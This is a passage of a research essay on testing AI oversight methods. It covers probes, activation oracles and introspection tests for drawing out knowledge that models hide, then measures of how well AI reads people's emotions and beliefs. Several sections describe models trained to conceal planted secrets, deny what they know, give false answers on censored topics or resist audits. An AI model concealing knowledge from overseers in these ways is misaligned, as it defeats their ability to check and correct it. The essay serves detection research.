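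The metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The copier's equivalent is a model that perfectly predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. It gives real and fake positives the same score, so its AUROC is also 0.5.

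Roger and colleagues also trained a model on the true values to find the best score a method could reach. Without this ceiling, a low score could mean that the base model can't work out where the diamond is. They report that the task is easy on the diamond programs for a model trained on the true values. Across their four datasets, detection methods that didn't use the true values beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the ceiling.

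The reference measurement is exact for the programs but not for another dataset, of stories about an AI that must make a certain profit. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what an auditor would find by, for example, calling the bank, and supplied the "true" answer to whether the money was really in the account. That dataset therefore measures agreement with GPT-4. People designed the discrepancies in all four datasets, so the tests don't show whether a method would catch tampering that an AI had invented.

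### Reading an estimate from activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, or activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small model that turns those activations into an estimate. A linear probe multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. To train the probe, researchers run the model on statements known to be true or false, record the activations, and choose the weights that best predict the labels. A simpler method sets the weights to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. If those averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the weights would be (2, 0), so the probe would use only the first activation. Either kind of probe can score new statements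 without relying on what the model writes.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes still work when the model's answers are wrong, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" but make a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", the models trained on addition accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

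The most demanding test used probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can check only easy answers and doesn't know when the model stops being truthful. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either. A probe that learned to predict the model's answer would reproduce Bob's mistakes.

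The best probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues compared them with two other probes, a floor trained to match Bob's answers and a ceiling trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling. The best method recovered 75% of the difference, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, and it recovered 89% when the questions didn't also become harder. The 75% is an average of results that ranged from 40% on a set of science questions to 92% on two other sets, leaving aside two sets where the floor and ceiling were too close for a useful comparison.

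Probes on middle layers usually matched the true answers, while those on later layers, closer to the model's output, were less predictable.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that only warns that an answer may be untrustworthy. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers for Alice's easy questions, and flags any question whose scores are far from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But every untruthful case also contained Bob's name instead of Alice's, which may have made these cases easier to flag than mistakes without such a marker.

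### When a probe finds something other than the truth

Labels from people can contain people's mistakes, so a method that needs no labels is attractive. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a linear probe whose two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The probe's loss is

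[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The loss's first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Since 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues used a labelled set to determine this.

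The more serious criticism is that truth isn't the only feature that reverses when a statement is negated. "Bob would accept this" and "the overseer would accept this" reverse too, and a probe for either can have as low a loss as a probe for the truth. The method avoids copying people's labels, but it could still find what people believe instead of the truth.

Mallen and colleagues' results fit this criticism. When they trained contrast-consistent search on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the difference between floor and ceiling on Bob's hard ones. When they trained it on questions from both characters, which is closer to its inventors' intended use, it recovered only 15%, even though they used correct labels to choose the direction. With Bob's prompts in the data, the method could pick up other differences between a "yes" and a "no" instead of truth.

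Choosing a probe's direction can also make a useless probe look informative, because reversing the sign of a random probe with an AUROC of 0.3 raises its AUROC to 0.7. Mallen and colleagues therefore scored ten million random probes and found that fairly good ones were somewhat common, including some that followed the truth and some that followed the character in the prompt. So a probe that scores above 0.5 may be no more informative than a lucky random one.

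A probe trained on correct labels has a similar problem, since the labels might fit "true" and "what a careful person would say" equally well. Scoring the probe separately on misleading cases can show which of the two it learned, provided that a careful person would get some of those cases wrong.

### Models with planted secrets

In more recent tests, researchers plant a fact in a model and train it to deny knowing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of such models, extending a word game they had introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The User Gender models answer as if they knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but deny knowing. Models in the third family follow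 instructions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without revealing the instructions' content.

The overseer in these tests was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. As a baseline, it guessed from the prompt and reply alone. The researchers then added the output of a method for drawing out the secret and measured whether the guesses improved. They also checked that the models used their secrets. When asked for hints about a word of its choice, for example, a Taboo model usually chose its secret word. Without this check, a failure to find the secret could mean that training hadn't planted it.

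The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this method, which needed no access to the activations, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 tasks. Methods that read activations also helped, but less. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words the model would predict if its processing stopped at a middle layer. As a control, the researchers applied the same methods to the original model, which had no secret. This almost never helped the auditor, so the useful information came from the planted secret, not the prompt.

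When the researchers asked the model directly for the Taboo word, almost every method failed, probably because the model could decline without representing the word. Any method that reads activations has this limit, because it can recover only what the model is representing when the activations are read.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It is the closest thing so far to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted to add to the SmartVault. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. In most of these, the oracle had to give the words before or after the point where the activations came from. In the rest, it had to answer questions about things like the model's instructions or whether a statement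 was true.

To pass an activation v to the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Although the oracles had never seen activations from a model with a planted secret, they found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. For the Base64 instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. A harder test used models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open-weight models named the right fact about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Asking the open-weight models directly worked much better, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly.

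An oracle can answer correctly without extracting anything from the activations beyond the text. It may reconstruct the nearby words from the activations and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. It may also answer from its own knowledge, since it is itself a capable language model. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports tests designed to rule out these explanations, and the oracles did badly on them.

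In one test, the experimenters gave a model either a complete puzzle or the same puzzle with a necessary fact missing. They then made the model continue with the same words in both cases, so that only its internal state could reveal the difference. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it never identified what was missing. In another test, they asked the oracle which number a model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem. The oracle kept replying "10" or "12", even when the answer was −8369. On topics that Chinese developers censor, an oracle given no activations answered as well as or better than one that received them.

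These results are a reason for caution about the method, but the puzzle test would be more informative with a ceiling like the one for the diamond programs, because the activations at those words may not have contained the missing fact.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training and also found that the original oracle could detect more than its accuracy suggested. On a task of detecting when a model was merely agreeing with its user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. It nearly always answered "no", but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right. This bias toward "no" may not explain the earlier failure reported by Jakkli and colleagues, because their AUROCs were also low, at 0.55 to 0.60. The two groups may have used different tasks or scored the answers differently.

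The new oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal. They also suggest asking an oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. Out of 100 cases, the filter removes about 52 wrong answers and 28 right ones. This is useful if avoiding wrong answers matters more than keeping right ones, but the filter would not remove an answer that the oracle gives by default, such as "10".

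*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a training method that needs no labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards both for a close match. Auditing agents that used these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But training rewards descriptions that the second model can use, and the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples showed that useful answers need not be true, so tests with known answers are still necessary.

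In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, so no outside reader has to interpret the model's activations.

### Injecting a known concept

Researchers can also create the hidden variable while the model is running. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the experimenter takes a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as oceans, and adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model is then asked whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Someone who reads only the conversation doesn't know whether the experimenter added a concept or which one it was.

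According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. Choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result, unless the experimenter chooses the settings with one set of concepts and tests with another.

The test has two hidden variables, whether a concept was injected and which one, and a model can be accurate about one but not the other. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could often detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". An overseer who saw that such a model was right about the injection might wrongly trust its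 answer about the concept.

False alarms matter too, because a model that always claims to notice something will never miss an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Even if a model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The paper reports the ability to detect injections mainly in models that had been through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

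*Training Introspective Behavior (2025)* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model could then name some that had not appeared in its training. This method is useful because experimenters can create as many injections as they like, each with a known true value. But injections come from outside the model, so a model that has learned to report them may be no better at reporting a conclusion it reached by itself.

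### Whether planted knowledge is too easy to find

The same doubt applies to most of these tests. If planting a fact in a model leaves traces that ordinary learning doesn't, a method could pass a test by detecting those traces and still fail on the knowledge people want, which the model learned in the ordinary way.

There is good evidence for such marks. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each finetuned for a narrow purpose. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on unrelated text, and could still tell what the finetuning had been about. They conclude that such narrow training leaves artificially strong marks compared with realistic training. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training, and no such copy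 exists for something that a model gradually worked out while learning to predict text.

The success rate on planted secrets depends on how the secrets were planted, as well as on the method used to find them. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models almost entirely on the secret, and found that methods that read activations did unrealistically well. Those methods did worse after they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that, among 56 models with planted behaviours, those that had learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Further training the models not to confess made the audits harder still.

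Planted facts, such as a secret word or a user's gender, are also things that people already have concepts for. The secrets described here therefore don't test the direct translator's hardest task, which would be to express in human terms what a predictor represents in some quite different way.

The objection is weaker for Mallen and colleagues' models, because the experimenters planted Bob's mistakes, and the models had probably learned much of the arithmetic and general knowledge before the experiment. However, the experimenters also trained them on Alice's correct answers, which may have made the truth easier to read.

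*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to avoiding the objection, because the researchers didn't plant the facts or the concealment in the models. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about them but sometimes give true ones, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects and scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

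Without any special method, ten answers from one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts. After it was trained to be honest about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. Since that training contained nothing about the censored subjects, the facts must have come from what the model had already learned. Linear probes could also detect many of its false answers. They were trained on pairs of examples about unrelated subjects, in which the statement was the same but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. Asking a model whether its own answer was accurate, while presenting the answer as another model's, worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model.

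The experiment also shows that planted secrets can be a poor guide to which methods work elsewhere. Cywiński and colleagues made the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. This worked very well on two of their three tasks, but it made the censored models' answers less honest than using no method. Other methods worked in both settings, including letting the model continue a reply that the researchers had begun.

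Still, this only partly answers the objection. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference facts and another model checked them, so the facts could contain errors that the two models share. More importantly, the models learned these facts from text that people had written, and anyone outside the censors' reach can look them up. The experiment shows that methods can recover human knowledge that a model conceals, but not that they can recover something no person has worked out.

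### A result that would answer the objection

In all of these experiments, the experimenter knows the answer or could look it up, so a method could pass by reporting what a well-informed person would say. It would beat a method that copies the overseer on every case that misleads the overseer, because the experimenter is well informed. It would still be simulating a human, just a better-informed one, and it would fail when the experimenter was wrong too.

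Testing on outcomes that nobody knows yet would close this gap. Suppose developers train a model to predict patients' later scans from earlier ones, without giving it any diagnoses. To predict how a growth will develop, the model may have to represent something close to malignancy. The experimenters train a probe on growths that doctors find easy to classify, freeze it, and record its estimates for new patients before anyone takes a biopsy. They then score the probe on the patients whose growths the biopsies show the doctors misjudged.

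Interpreting a high score would require two controls, because the malignancy might be visible in the scan itself and a probe could learn to detect it without any help from the model. The experimenters should train the same kind of probe on the raw scans and on the activations of an untrained model. They should also train a probe on biopsy results from other patients, to estimate the highest score a probe could reach. If the original probe scored close to that ceiling and well above both controls, it would have recovered knowledge that nobody had planted and that the doctors didn't have. If the ceiling was high but the original probe did no better than the controls, that would be strong evidence for the objection.

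If doctors misjudged 4% of growths, the study would again have to follow about 8,000 patients to get an interval of ±5 points. Doctors seldom take a biopsy of a growth that looks harmless, so the experimenters would need some other way to learn what happened to those patients, such as years of follow-up or checks on a random sample. Otherwise the test would leave out most of the malignant growths that doctors mistook for harmless ones.

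An easier approach is to check whether results on planted knowledge predict results on knowledge that models acquired by themselves. Researchers could rank a dozen methods on planted secrets, rank them again on several kinds of self-acquired knowledge, and compare the rankings. If the rankings mostly matched, developers could use planted secrets to choose between methods, even if the success rates on those secrets were too high. The comparison with censored models is a first attempt at this, and the results so far are mixed.

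## Testing estimates of what people feel, believe and want

No laboratory test can show whether a customer who writes "thank you" feels grateful, so researchers testing an AI's estimates of mental states have to choose some other measurement to compare them with. An AI that looks accurate by one measurement may look inaccurate by another.

Most collections of emotional speech and writing come with observer labels, which are other people's judgements of the speaker's or writer's mental state. These labels are cheap to collect, but scoring an AI against them measures its agreement with the observers. Researchers who want to measure accuracy instead have four main alternatives.

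| Reference measurement | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report in the moment | What people say they feel now | They may hide the feeling or have no word for it |
| Self-report on watching a recording | What people remember feeling, with the footage as a reminder | The footage shows them the same cues that observers use |
| State induced by an experimenter | What the experimenter tried to make people feel | The attempt may fail |
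| Belief fixed by what a person could see | What the person had evidence for | They may not have noticed it |

For what people want, researchers mostly have to rely on self-reports, because behaviour alone can't settle a person's goal.

### Empathic accuracy

Psychologists call the ability to infer someone's changing thoughts and feelings *empathic accuracy*. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to measure it. In the one William Ickes developed, researchers film a person, the target, in conversation. The target then watches the film, which stops at certain points, and reports what they were thinking and feeling at each. Other people watch the film with the same stops and guess what the target was thinking and feeling. Independent coders rate how well each guess matches the target's report, on a scale of three or four points.

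The other method, named after Levenson, Ruef and Zaki, tests only judgments of how good or bad the target felt. The target describes an emotional experience on film, then watches the film while moving a slider between "extremely negative" and "extremely positive" to rate how they felt. The people being tested also watch the film and move a slider to show how they think the target felt. *Not As Good as You Think?*, for example, averaged both sets of ratings over two-second periods and correlated them.

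Someone could track the rises and falls in a target's mood without knowing whether she was thinking about her mother or her rent. Hodges and colleagues report that in one study that tested both abilities, people's scores on the two were uncorrelated. "Accurate about feelings" can therefore mean different things depending on the test.

A correlation also ignores the overall level. If a target rates three moments 6, 7 and 8, and an observer guesses 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every guess is four points too low. Many studies of emotion in speech use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) instead:

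CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²],

where ρ is the ordinary correlation, and σ and μ are each set's standard deviation and mean. A CCC of 1 means that the two sets of ratings are identical. The observer's guesses would get about 0.08, because the difference between the means is so large.

Both methods treat the target's own report as the right answer. *Change in Objective Measure of Empathic Accuracy Following Social Cognitive Training* calls these reports the target's "true" thoughts and feelings. That is too strong, because targets who watch themselves on film are partly remembering and partly interpreting what they see. But their reports do draw on memories that observers don't have.

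Language models do well on tests of this kind. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models inferred the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, some of whom had seen and heard the speakers on video. Having only the transcript may be less of a disadvantage than it seems, because Hodges and colleagues report that people's accuracy in the Ickes method depends more on the target's words than on nonverbal cues.

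### What authors meant and what readers saw

A model that is as accurate as a person may still not be very accurate. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from the 123 social media users in the United States who wrote them. The users labelled each of their posts with as many of 28 categories as applied (27 emotions and "neutral"). Six other people also labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts too.

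Li and colleagues measured precision (the share of the labels given that the author had also chosen), recall (the share of the author's labels that the annotator found) and F1, which combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The figures below are macro averages, which means that each category counts equally, however rare it is.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
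|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models had the highest F1, but their precision was no better than that of people similar to the post's author. Their advantage was entirely in recall, so they probably named more emotions per post. People might have scored closer to the models if the researchers had encouraged them to name more emotions too. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

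Li and colleagues asked people which emotions their own posts expressed. Someone who felt humiliated but joked about it could correctly choose "amusement". These labels can therefore be used to test estimates of what people meant to express, which may differ from what they felt.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked 1,101 people for 7,200 posts that combined text and images. The participants described the event behind each post, and recorded separately what they had felt about the event and what the post expressed. Three readers then tried to reconstruct the participants' answers for 1,440 of the posts.

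| | Two readers compared | One reader against the author | Majority of three readers against the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Average F1 for six emotions | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Readers agreed with each other more than with the author, and taking a majority vote barely helped, as one would expect if the same cues misled them all. The gap was largest for joy. Measured against the author, a single reader was slightly better at identifying sadness than joy. But two readers usually agreed about whether a post was joyful, so the readers' labels alone might have made joy look like the easiest emotion to identify.

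Bagdon and colleagues trained models on other authors' labels, and these models reached an F1 of about 0.51, close to that of the readers' majority vote. A lack of suitable training labels therefore can't fully explain the low scores. The models did about as well when a random picture replaced the real one, so the image made little difference.

The readers did even worse on the reasons behind the feelings. They had to estimate how each author had judged the event on 21 scales, such as how sudden or how pleasant it was. They were about as far from the authors' answers as someone who gave the average answer for each scale without reading the post.

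Other tests against writers' own labels have had similar results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), human annotators matched the writer's self-report in about half of cases, and language models did so in about 40% or more. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) found that none of the models tested scored above 40% on feelings people had disclosed themselves, unless the researchers first gave the models examples or training. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though even a more capable model can't recover information that the post doesn't contain.

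### Observer labels and self-reports of the same speech

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether a model trained on observer labels can estimate what speakers say they feel. They used two common scales for emotion, activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). They trained models on podcast clips that observers had rated, then tested the models on MuSE, a collection of 273 spontaneous monologues. Each speaker had rated their own activation and valence straight after speaking, and observers had rated short segments of the recordings.

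| What the model estimates | CCC against observer labels | CCC against self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the audio | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the audio | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence, from the transcript | 0.62 | 0.32 |

A developer who had only the observer labels would conclude that the speech model could estimate activation moderately well, but its estimates were almost useless for predicting the speakers' own reports.

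The model's errors come mostly from its training labels, which were the observers' ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues also compared those ratings with the speakers' own, and found a CCC of −0.18 for activation and 0.35 for valence. A model that copied the observers perfectly would have got the same scores, so the transcript model's 0.32 on valence was close to the limit set by its training labels.

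The models did much better when the content mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5, using criteria such as whether the speaker was describing a real or hypothetical event. gpt-oss-20B's valence estimates had a CCC of 0.8 with self-reports at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but close to zero at levels 1 and 2. This is probably because people show more of what they feel when they talk about something that matters to them.

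Another possible explanation is that significant events make people feel very good or very bad. Correlations are higher when the true values are more spread out, even if the estimates are no more precise. For example, if an estimator's typical error is 1 point, its correlation with the true values is 0.89 when those values have a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this doesn't rule it out, because very good and very bad feelings would cancel out. Comparing the average size of the errors at each level of significance would show how much of the improvement comes from more precise estimates.

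### How the choice of self-report changes the result

El-Tawil and colleagues also tested the models on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations whose speakers rated their own emotions after watching recordings of themselves. Observers look far more accurate when measured against these self-ratings.

| | MuSE: speakers rated themselves after speaking | IEMOCAP: speakers rated themselves while reviewing a recording |
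|---|---|---|
| Observers against self-report, activation | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| Observers against self-report, valence | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Speech model against self-report, activation | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Speech model against self-report, valence | 0.26 | 0.42 |

El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports probably explains the higher agreement. Speakers who watch themselves on a recording see and hear the same things as the observers, so they may rate how they look instead of how they felt. If so, the scores are higher partly because the self-reports, which serve as the reference measurement, are closer to the observers' ratings.

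But the two collections differ in other ways. The speakers in IEMOCAP were actors, who were trying to make an emotion visible, and they rated clips averaging about four seconds. Speakers in MuSE gave one rating to a monologue of about two minutes, during which their feelings may have changed several times. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need both kinds of report from the same speakers about the same speech.

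*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a vision-language model on people working with a robot. The model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to observers' annotations in one study and 0.693 to participants' self-reports in another. The second score may be lower because the model could see people's faces and posture but not what they felt. However, the participants reported their emotions only after the robot had finished handing them objects, so they may have misremembered or rationalized their first reactions.

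### Trying to produce a known feeling

If experimenters could reliably make people feel a particular emotion, they would know the true value without asking. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) shows why this is difficult. In 2,148 written conversations, 179 participants played customers with a problem, such as one with a flight or an online order. They thought they were talking to a chatbot, but a human operator wrote the replies, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending.

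The operators were best at producing negative endings. Conversations they tried to end positively finished with about the same valence as those they tried to end neutrally. An experimenter who used the intended ending as the true value would therefore have labelled many neutral customers as happy. Annotators judged valence from the customers' messages, so even the successful cases show only that the operators changed what people wrote.

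After their first conversation, participants also labelled the emotions in their own messages. Labat and colleagues compared these labels with those of three observers, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The observers agreed with each other fairly well (0.61), but much less with the participants (0.21).

In more than 70% of the cases where either the participant or the observer chose fear, relief or admiration, only the participant chose it. For desire, only the observer chose it in 91% of cases. Observers seem to have relied on explicit words such as "want" and "thank you", and they often chose gratitude when the participant reported relief. A model trained on the observers' labels would learn to treat "thank you" as meaning gratitude.

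Since the participants were playing a role, some may have reported what a customer in that position would feel rather than what they felt themselves. Real customers might agree with observers more or less than these participants did.

### Beliefs and what people could see

A person's surroundings can determine what they believe, at least when the belief is simple, so a tester can know the belief without asking. In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists designed for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally couldn't see the move, so she still believes the marble is in the basket.

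In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) tested language models' estimates of what people believed and intended in six real dialogues. In each dialogue, one person searched a building for coloured boxes while another, who had an incomplete map, gave directions over an audio link. After each of the 1,142 utterances, human annotators used the transcripts to record what each person believed, intended and had agreed to do. Three language models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, did the same. For the reference measurement, human annotators also had video from the searcher's head-mounted camera. If the transcript suggested that the searcher was in room 2 but the video showed room 3, they could correct the annotation.

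In total, the records made from transcripts differed from the reference 1,265 times each for o3-mini and Gemma, 1,578 times for the human annotators and 3,398 times for Claude. These totals don't show that o3-mini and Gemma were more accurate than people, because language models counted the differences. Each model judged its own records, and Claude also judged the humans'. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one dialogue by hand, only 52% of the differences Claude had counted in the human records were correct, compared with 88% of those o3-mini had counted in its own. The human annotators may therefore have been much more accurate than their total suggests.

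The low human performance shows that a transcript often isn't enough to tell what someone believes, because speakers don't mention everything they see.

The video is better evidence than the transcript, but it doesn't record beliefs. It shows that a pink box was in view, not whether the searcher noticed it or mistook it for a red one. Researchers can rely on this method for beliefs that follow directly from what someone saw, such as Sally's, but less so for beliefs that also depend on attention or memory.

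### Characters whose thoughts are on record

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by simulating people whose thoughts they can record. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToMATO* that collecting self-reports from people in conversation is expensive, raises privacy problems and may be inaccurate. They therefore had a language model, Llama 3, play both characters in 753 conversations. Before each line of dialogue, the model wrote a thought beginning with words such as "I feel" or "I think that she wants". The other character never saw these thoughts.

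The researchers turned the thoughts into about 5,400 multiple-choice questions. A test-taker reads the dialogue without the thoughts and picks what a character was thinking at a certain line. The wrong options are the same character's thoughts at other points in the conversation, so a general impression of the character isn't enough to answer correctly.

Some questions are about what one character thinks the other believes, feels or wants. The hardest involve misunderstandings, such as when Alice feels frustrated but Bob thinks she is relieved. To answer correctly, the test-taker has to distinguish Alice's feeling from Bob's estimate of it, just as a reporter has to distinguish the diamond from what its owner thinks about it.

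| Questions about beliefs | Best model | GPT-4o mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a character believes | 82.1% | 76.3% | 87.5% |
| What one character thinks the other believes | 69.7% | 65.2% | 87.5% |
| The same, where the character is wrong | 62.8% | 60.2% | 84.4% |

These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between them may also be unfair. On the questions about what a character believes, the two highest scores came from the model that wrote the conversations and its successor. Both may be able to predict the style of thought in those conversations more easily than other models can.

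The recorded thought is also a limited kind of true value. It is the text the model wrote before the line of dialogue, so a test-taker can be exactly right or wrong about it, but it isn't what a person in that situation would have felt. A system that does well on ToMATO can infer one language model's hidden text from what it says. Real people may be harder to read because they often have feelings they haven't put into words.

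### When self-reports are wrong

Self-reports can also be wrong, because people forget, misjudge their own feelings, use words differently or prefer not to say. An AI that disagrees with someone's self-report might therefore be right. How much this matters depends on whether the errors in self-reports are random.

Let t be what a person feels, and let the self-report be s = t + e, where the error e is unrelated to both t and the AI's estimate x. The reliability R of the self-report is the share of its variance that comes from the feeling:

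R = var(t) / var(s).

Because the error is unrelated to x, it doesn't change the covariance between x and the report. It only makes the reports more spread out, which lowers the correlation:

corr(x, s) = corr(x, t) × √R.

Random errors in self-reports lower their correlation with an AI's estimates, an effect called *attenuation*. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with what people feel, and the self-reports have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.7, or about 0.67. A perfect estimator would get only 0.84. A researcher who knows the reliability can divide the observed correlation by √0.7 to recover 0.8. Random errors don't change which of two estimators looks better, since they shrink both correlations by the same factor.

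Attenuation from random error in the self-reports can't plausibly explain El-Tawil and colleagues' result for activation. If the speech model tracked the speakers' feelings as well as it tracked the observer labels, the self-reports would need a reliability of (0.03/0.48)², or about 0.4%, to bring its CCC down to 0.03, which means the speakers answered almost at random. This calculation treats the CCC as an ordinary correlation, which is only roughly right. It is more likely that people can feel excited without sounding excited, or that speakers and observers used the scale differently. For valence estimated from the transcript, the required reliability is (0.32/0.62)², or about 27%, which is still low, but random error could account for part of the drop.

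Errors that the AI can predict are more serious. Suppose people differ in how cheerful they like to sound, and this affects their reports. Their feelings, this habit and random error are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. One AI tracks feelings exactly, while another tracks feelings plus the habit, which it has learned from the way people write.

| What the AI tracks | Correlation with self-reports | Correlation with feelings |
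|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Feelings and the habit of sounding cheerful | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Ranking these two AIs by self-reports would put them in the wrong order, just as one person's answers favoured the copier over the better estimator. Asking people the same question twice wouldn't reveal the error, because they would sound equally cheerful both times, which would make their reports look very reliable. Researchers need a measurement that doesn't share the error, such as what people do later when they have something to lose by pretending.

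### Changing what people say they feel

An AI that talks to people can also influence their self-reports. Labat and colleagues instructed operators to exert a similar influence, though on what customers wrote in the conversation rather than on self-reports. Misunderstanding customers or refusing to cooperate made anger and annoyance more common, while clear explanations often led to neutral or grateful messages. Apologies and expressions of empathy worked less well than one might expect and often left customers annoyed.

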